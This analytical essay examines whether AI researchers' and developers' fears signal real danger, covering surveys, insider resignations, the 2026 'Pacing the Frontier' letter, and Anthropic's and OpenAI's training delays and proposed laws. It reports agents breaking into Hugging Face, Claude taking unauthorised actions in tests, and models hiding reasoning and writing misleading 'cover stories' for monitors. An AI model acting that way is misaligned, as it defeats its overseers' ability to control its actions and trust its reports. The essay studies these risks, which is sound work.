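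The engineers did not present their evidence well. Their charts left out the flights without damage, and damage had also occurred on one flight at 75°F, so the pattern was hard to see. Their worry made someone look at the O-rings, and the full flight record could have settled the argument. But the officials in effect asked them to prove the launch was unsafe. OpenAI similarly overrode its testers' unease about GPT-4o because the numbers looked good.

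*Challenger* is also a biased example. People remember Boisjoly because the shuttle broke apart, and have forgotten engineers elsewhere who were equally afraid of launches that went well. A fair test of whether engineers' fear is evidence of danger would count both.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has tried to measure worry among AI researchers more systematically. For the 2023 survey, her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part. The team asked each participant one of three questions about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median answer of 5% for two versions of the question and 10% for the third. According to the journal version, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending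 on the question, put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more.

Critics of the 2022 survey had suspected that worried people were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods responds with details of the 2023 survey, in which about 15% of the people contacted took part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The most convincing evidence is that people who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of machines smarter than humans also gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or something similar, so committed worriers cannot have produced that figure.

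But this check also weakens the survey as evidence of danger. If people who have hardly considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may come from general impressions rather than anything they learned in their work. AI Impacts itself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. It argues that the forecasts still refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried, which seems right.

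Self-selection can have a very large effect on a group's average estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to people who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among Grace's researchers. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, so selection does not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains much of it. Companies founded by people who fear AI are also self-selected groups.

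Researchers seemed much less alarmed when a survey asked a different question. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors to take a survey, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) analyses 4,260 responses. When asked to name the one thing that worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, 4% alignment and control, 7% jobs and 11% malicious use. Some 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology. They object that surveys like Grace's treat researchers as though they had special insight into the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain researchers are.

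The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher may put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The second survey may also have a larger problem with non-response. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed responses from about 4% of the people invited. In both surveys, most of the people invited didn't respond, and the researchers don't know what those people think.

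*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out, and surveys taken at a single time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Calm can also be a professional habit. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of an AI safety event that October, traces university researchers' dislike of speculation to the "AI winters", when the field lost its reputation after promising too much. Researchers learned to emphasise rigorous results over predictions. The account also mentions colleagues who say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but who otherwise live as before. They may be following roon's advice, and their calm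 is not evidence that they expect little to change.

In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This policy preference reflects the researchers' risk tolerance as well as their estimates of the danger, so on its own it cannot show that they have come to think AI is more dangerous.

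### Jacob Coxon and estimates from inside the laboratories

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

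Coxon's argument was narrower than the slogan. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. He said researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, adds that Coxon thought Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory.

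Much of this is testimony about how the companies make decisions, which Coxon had seen for himself. His view that superhuman systems are coming soon is a forecast, and watching models improve as an insider gives him some advantage in making it, but not a decisive one. He also probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by resigning, which is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong.

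The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at over 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that he described current risks as low. His estimate is therefore mostly a forecast about models that do not exist yet, and nobody can check it against the behaviour of today's models. His statement about the missing plan is more useful, because he is responsible for the work and would know whether a plan existed, and because the admission is awkward for his employer.

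Hubinger's agreement with Coxon is not independent evidence, because they worked at the same company, saw many of the same models and probably heard the same arguments.

Public estimates from other prominent figures are hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects many of them, from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Dario Amodei's estimate is between 10% and 25%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that people mean different things by "doom", such as extinction or permanent loss of power, and that their estimates depend heavily on what they assume about how AI will develop.

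LeCun and Amodei have both spent years close to the technology, yet their estimates differ by a factor of at least 1,000, so being an insider clearly does not tell someone the right number. A change of mind may be more informative, because a constant culture or temperament cannot easily explain it. Paul Christiano, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, has long been among the more worried experts, with an earlier estimate of 46%. In September 2026 he said that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. The timing is the new part of his view, and the change would be stronger evidence if he named the observations behind it so that others could examine them.

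### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some sceptics think that the companies encourage these fears to sell their products, because a model that could kill everyone would also seem capable enough to be useful to businesses. Others suspect that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, or that large companies want regulation that would keep small ones out. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", but both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

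*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives good reasons to reject company promotion as a general explanation for the fear. Many people with no company to promote share it. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar disaster, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

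The last point shows that Amodei did not invent the fear to sell Claude. It also shows that he had the fear long before he saw any model like Claude, so it was not a response to what such models do. Sceptics who think that people in the field were already afraid when they entered it can cite the same document.

Employees' sincere beliefs can also be good for business, and a company chooses which of them to publicise and when. Outsiders suspected a commercial motive in 2019, when OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. It is reasonable to give less weight to a warning in a product announcement than to one from somebody who has just given up their shares.

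Money more often gives people a reason to play down the danger. Employees who own shares lose money if governments restrict their company's products. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million. LeCun, who says he is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. His financial interest and Amodei's in Anthropic do not show that either man is wrong.

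When speaking up is risky, a developer's silence is weaker evidence of safety than known calm would be. If half of the frightened developers in the first row of the earlier table keep quiet, an observer would hear fear from 40% of developers when the danger is high and from 20% when it is low. A developer who speaks up still raises the estimated probability of high danger from 10% to 18%, because speaking up is twice as likely when the danger is high. A silent developer lowers it only to about 8%, whereas one known to be calm would lower it to 4%.

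The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, makes a better sceptical case, because it addresses the danger itself rather than the motives of the people who fear it. Runaway superintelligence would require an AI that keeps improving itself without human help, but he points out that today's systems improve particular components, towards goals that people have set. He compares this with attempts to build a living cell from simple chemicals. After seventy years, biologists have made considerable progress with the parts but still cannot make them sustain one another. He also asks what measure of success could have led an optimising machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity, a question that people who predict an intelligence explosion should be able to answer.

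Klainerman wrote in October, before Anthropic announced that Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. He had already allowed for such results, because he considers proving a famous conjecture different from inventing a new field of mathematics. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to redesign themselves or invent a new science, so someone could accept everything he says about superintelligence and still fear that ordinary successors to today's agents will escape control.

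### Doubts about unreleased models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (24 November 2026), Mills drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several people also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

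The number of sources is hard to interpret because the two companies employ thousands of people, and those who talk to a reporter about safety are likely to be the worried ones. If only 2% of 5,000 employees held these views, a reporter could still find 100 of them. The article is good evidence of serious disagreement, but it cannot show how most employees feel.

The sources' accounts are more informative than their number. They said that models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The failures of the summer make these claims more believable. They are claims about events, and the companies must have records that would confirm or refute them. In this respect the employees resemble Boisjoly, but outsiders cannot look up what happened in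 a private test as NASA's managers could look up the flight record.

The companies acknowledged the concern. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in had already shown this, and it makes the employees' fears more important.

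A company could test how well its employees' fear predicts ordinary faults. Before each release, it could ask staff privately whether they were uneasy and why, then compare their answers with what happened. Suppose staff were uneasy about 10 of 50 releases, and 4 of those 10 turned out to have serious faults, compared with 2 of the other 40. Unease would then be nearly five times as common before a bad release as before a good one, which is much stronger evidence than any in the table above. Private answers would also protect people who would lose money or promotion by objecting openly. No such record could exist for extinction, so a company would have to judge how far to trust people about that risk because they had been right about smaller failures.

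## September to December 2026: developers call for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees at several AI companies who feared what their companies were building published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the frontier* means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up. By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed training its next model, and its chief executive was proposing laws that would slow other developers too.

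### The employees' letter

The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. They said society might need to slow AI development to gain time, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the technical or political tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

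The letter soon had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, as did several of Anthropic's founders, including Amodei. Roon, who in 2024 had described worrying about AGI's arrival as idle anxiety, also signed.

The signatories were asking for less than the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had wanted in 2023. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that people could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether that time would ever come, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan. The 2023 letter had also offered no way to verify a pause, and the new request addressed this.

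Andrew Trask, whose count Mowshowitz reprints, compared an early list of signatories with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are weak evidence of what the other employees thought, since people decline to sign letters for many reasons. The seniority of the signatories is more informative, because a chief scientist ought to know how close a company is to automating its research.

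Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter played down the danger. By his account, some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2% to 20%, and others at more than 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, somebody would close it immediately. His judgement about risk tolerance is hard to fault, but a bridge has an owner who can close it, and the signatories complained that nobody can do the same for AI across several companies and countries.

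### The first slowdowns

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, although OpenAI expected the world to need a slower pace only "at some point in the future". Altman had written much the same in February 2023. The two companies had disagreed in June about who should decide. Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, while OpenAI held that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

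OpenAI slowed down first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI announced a pause in some model work after finding that Astra, a model it was preparing, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue at full speed.

Two weeks later Anthropic explained a pause of its own. Claude had taken unauthorised actions during tests that Anthropic ran without the model's usual safeguards against hacking. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company paused some training, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave its pretraining researchers security tasks. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous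 work. OpenAI never set such criteria for GPT-2. They matter because writing down what must improve makes it harder for a company to end a pause when it becomes inconvenient.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same month over the race to improve them. Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him.

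The first was *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei thought it had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he argued that more capable agents that were equally misaligned could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such agents might take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

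The figure of 6 to 12 months is a guess, but Amodei reasoned from the near miss in the right way. He asked what the same failure would do in a stronger system, instead of taking comfort from how little it did in July. Wildavsky hoped people would learn from small failures in this way, though the lesson Amodei drew was to slow down.

Amodei did not think a pause would have made sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology with "experiments on bacteria". He wrote that today's models are an almost endless source of insight. He believed that if developers spent even an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical abilities, they could greatly reduce the risk.

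This argument is only partly convincing. It explains why alignment researchers can do more with extra time now, but the 2023 letter also asked for shared safety rules and outside audits, which did not depend on having better models to study. Three years later, the employees at the leading companies wrote that the world still lacked the means to slow down together. A pause in 2023 could have given people time to work on developing those means.

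Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

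Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei compared this step to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. He called it the key to verifying any promise about pace, which seems right, because a company that says it has slowed down can continue in private, and its competitors have no other way to find out.

### Why he rejects a full stop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

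The benefits are personal to Amodei. In September he wrote that his father had died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Bostrom's calculations about deaths during a delay concern people in the same position, but they do not rule out a slowdown, and Amodei does not use them to argue against one.

Amodei's argument depends most on his belief that safe AI is possible. He objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and says that developers and governments can make the risk very small through good choices. He is right that the risk is not fixed, which is a fair objection to calculations like Jones's that take the yearly danger as given. But it does not follow that the available choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without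 arguing for it. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment science had said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Amodei did not say what evidence would persuade him to stop. In 2023, Altman promised to change OpenAI's plans if releases proved harmful, but he also did not say what evidence would persuade him.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay outlines a law based on five principles. The table draws on passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and, for the fifth principle, on *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

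| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Have government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly an employee's access, so they can judge whether safety practices are adequate and work as described |
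| A speed limit | Bar companies from using a much more capable new model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Pacing the frontier | Limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block training or deployment past certain levels of ability unless safety has improved to match |

Amodei would also let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public were unacceptable. This power would cover models a company never intends to release, such as OpenAI's research prototype.

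Anthropic's CEO wrote that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could be stricter in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Under his proposal, companies that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, agrees with him on both points.

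Of the two methods in the last row, Amodei prefers to block models that lack matching safeguards, because companies that can go ahead once they solve their safety problems have a reason to develop safer technology. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Lifland writes for, prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is cruder, but an inspector can measure computing power without deciding whether a model is safe.

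Lifland thinks the science of assessing AI risk is so weak that any decision about whether to block a model will involve contested judgements. He would still give the government the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own plans. Amodei's method gives companies better incentives than a cap if evaluators can tell a safe model from one that merely passes tests. Until they can, his method may reward companies for writing persuasive safety documents, and a cap looks more dependable.

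### What Anthropic delayed

Along with his proposals, Amodei announced several delays at Anthropic, and some news reports conflated them. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports one delay as a pause in release, but the essay describes it as a delay in training. Johnson's article applies the six weeks to both a model's public release and its use by employees, which the essay treats as separate decisions.

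| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Amodei's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | He gives no length | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring |
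| Use of each new frontier model in research on improving later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | To take a first step towards a speed limit |

*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The *weights* are the numbers it learns, and anyone who steals them has the model. Because the six-week delay is to pretraining, it concerns a model that did not yet exist. The delay may postpone a release in 2027, but Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that Anthropic's current models remained available.

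Anthropic had also paused general releases, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That was a separate decision about models it had already built.

Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the pretraining delay (reprinted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This statement is compatible with his September essay, in which he gave an incident at OpenAI as one of his reasons for wanting a slower pace. It also distinguishes this delay from the summer's pauses at both companies, which followed failures. A company that acts before anything goes wrong has at least shifted the burden of proof in the direction Brundage wanted.

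Anthropic used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Amodei. Nolan reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but the published passages include no criteria for judging that progress.

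### How much time the delays buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has a point about the lead one company has over another, but six weeks looks very short compared with the time that safety research needs.

Using a model, Lifland's group estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and staff can use any better methods they develop when training starts.

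The waiting period has a larger effect because it delays the tool that speeds up the research. For these figures, Lifland assumes that the rule applies throughout the period when AI is rapidly improving AI.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

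These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the group generally expects very fast progress. Even so, they show a gap in Amodei's plan. In September he hoped for an extra year or two. The waiting period he recommended would add a few months, and the one Anthropic has adopted would add weeks. The rest would have to come from the fifth principle, which is the least specific of the five and depends most on government action.

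Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14 days. He had earlier compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to about 50. After the second essay, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure. In either case, he wants the driver to stop.

Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of greatest danger. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. The longer waits would come close to what Amodei asked for in September, but only if nothing else moved forward during them. Lifland's estimates are lower because researchers could keep using the previous model.

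### A pause, an agreement or more resilience

The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. According to Lifland, the pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and the two countries would then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

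Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks a year or two would help a great deal. Domestic rules might provide much of that time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slower progress. The United States could not slow down for that long alone, because Amodei estimates that its lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Lifland is right, an agreement with China is necessary.

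Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers fear a pause would hand the lead to China, partly because Chinese models that anyone can download are closing the gap. But a three-month pause would use up only a quarter to a half of a lead of 6 to 12 months, and Lifland's plan allows the companies to resume. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, which slow China without requiring its consent.

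How much weight the worry deserves depends on the estimated risk of losing control of advanced AI. Someone who thinks people will probably control it has good reason to care which government has it first. There is much less reason to care if a system built in a hurry would probably escape control, as others think, because neither government would control it.

Other opponents fear the power that a slowdown would require. Mowshowitz mentions people who see "international tyranny" in any groundwork for an agreement. He dismisses them briskly, but the underlying concern is serious. An authority that decides who may train a model could favour companies already ahead, or refuse to give up its powers. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter promised to fight any permanent pause and feared a bureaucracy of "endless unachievable gates".

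In response, Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them would also help. But racing also concentrates power. If AI begins to build its own successors, the first company to reach that point may pull away from the others, and the public would have even less say in that outcome than in a law.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call for more effort to make society resilient. They accept that AI will keep improving quickly but argue that its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. Their approach resembles Wildavsky's. Its great advantage is that a hospital or a power company can repair its software without waiting for the United States and China to agree, but it offers less protection against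 an AI system that nobody can contain.

Resilience also takes time to build. Project Glasswing's partners found flaws faster than maintainers could repair them, so slower progress at the frontier would have left fewer flaws unrepaired when other developers caught up. Altman said in July that the industry might have to set a slower pace to give society time to "harden" around new abilities. People who favour resilience can therefore support some pacing even if they doubt the more extreme forecasts.

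### Whether a company can afford its own caution

Axios describes the companies as caught in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If that is their situation, only enforcement will slow them, not promises. But a company that fears losing control of its own AI might prefer to go slowly if it knows its competitors are too. It would then need reassurance more than punishment, and embedded evaluators could provide some of that reassurance.

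The companies' public statements fit the second description better, but their conduct is harder to interpret. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and has adopted one of 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026), a Reuters report, presents the difference as a sign of the pressure on companies to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors. Amodei says even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. Both explanations can be true. Anthropic has gone furthest with the measures that delay it least, such as admitting evaluators.

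Anthropic now faced pressure from public shareholders, as its shares had begun trading on 19 November. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) calls its $81 billion public offering the largest on record. The shares dipped below the offer price of $83 in the week before the essay. On the day Amodei announced the delays, they rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85.

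One day's trading is poor evidence that caution is good for business. Investors may have been reacting to rumours, spread over the weekend, that Anthropic's AI had found a way to defeat encryption. They may also have decided that a six-week delay would cost the company very little, which is roughly what Lifland's model implies. A better test would be a delay long enough for a competitor to release a superior model, and no company had yet publicly accepted one.

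Amodei thinks that commercial forces can also reward caution, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. This is a plausible way to spread practices that are easy to adopt. It is less likely to get companies to accept a long delay, because a competitor can exploit the delay by carrying on.

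Amodei also acknowledges that a company has more influence over the others when it leads, but that leading speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore runs two races, one to superintelligence and one to better practices, and draws its competitors into both. He adds that, as Amodei concedes, a company that is behind can still push others toward better practices to some extent. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

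A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used rough numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic develops it quickly, and 60% when a competitor does, then stopping makes a good outcome less likely. But this assumes that Anthropic would otherwise be first and that nobody would follow its example. If Anthropic has only an even chance of being first, continuing gives a 70% chance of a good outcome. If a halt by every company would raise that chance to 95%, Anthropic would do better to stop alone as long as there was more than about a 29% chance that this would make the others stop too. These numbers are invented, and the real chance of making the others stop may well be lower than 29%. As with the case for racing in 2023, the answer depends on how competitors would respond.

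The same commenter thought that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about six weeks that autumn. If that is right, Anthropic's delay may not have set it back relative to OpenAI at all. The two companies would also have slowed by similar amounts without an agreement, Anthropic by choice and OpenAI out of necessity.

Developers could agree to slow down more easily if a law supported it. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter warned that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust problems, since the law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. Amodei wants government support for this reason. The prospects for such support had improved by December. Johnson reports that the Democrats' leader in the House of Representatives had said regulating AI would be a top priority for the party's new majority, and Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline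 with China for reporting incidents.

### Pacing and iterative deployment

OpenAI originally argued for iterative deployment on the grounds that people learn from each system in time to make the next one safer. Whether pausing releases and postponing training conflicts with that argument depends on how long people need to learn from one model compared with how long developers take to produce the next.

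In a comment on the July letter, Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that at the current pace new models would significantly raise the stakes "every couple of weeks". If a developer needs eight weeks to understand a failure and releases a stronger model every two, it will have released four more before it can apply the lesson. Those releases would still produce information, but too late to be useful. Slower development would restore the time for learning that the case for iterative deployment depends on. Alexander had made a similar complaint in 2023, when OpenAI's releases were months apart.

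Rushing can also waste time. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up this argument as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". At OpenAI, for example, a week spent on the warning signs in May might have prevented more than a month of halted training that summer. The argument applies to failures that a company survives and must then clean up, but it gives a company no selfish reason to avoid a risk that falls mostly on other people.

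Pacing does change the policy in two ways. Developers now hold models back until safeguards are ready, whereas the case for early release was that only public use would show which safeguards they needed. Amodei's remark about bacteria also weakens part of the original argument. If researchers could learn so little from 2023 models about the alignment of today's agents, then years of practice on weak systems were less useful for alignment than OpenAI had claimed, though the lessons about misuse have stayed more relevant.

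The Hugging Face incident gives a rough idea of how long the interval should be. OpenAI began investigating about seven weeks after the first warning sign, and METR and Redwood Research published their analysis about three months after that sign. A 14-day wait would have ended more than a month before OpenAI knew it had a serious problem. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Sixty days would have lasted until the investigation was under way, and 90 days until about when the analysis was published.
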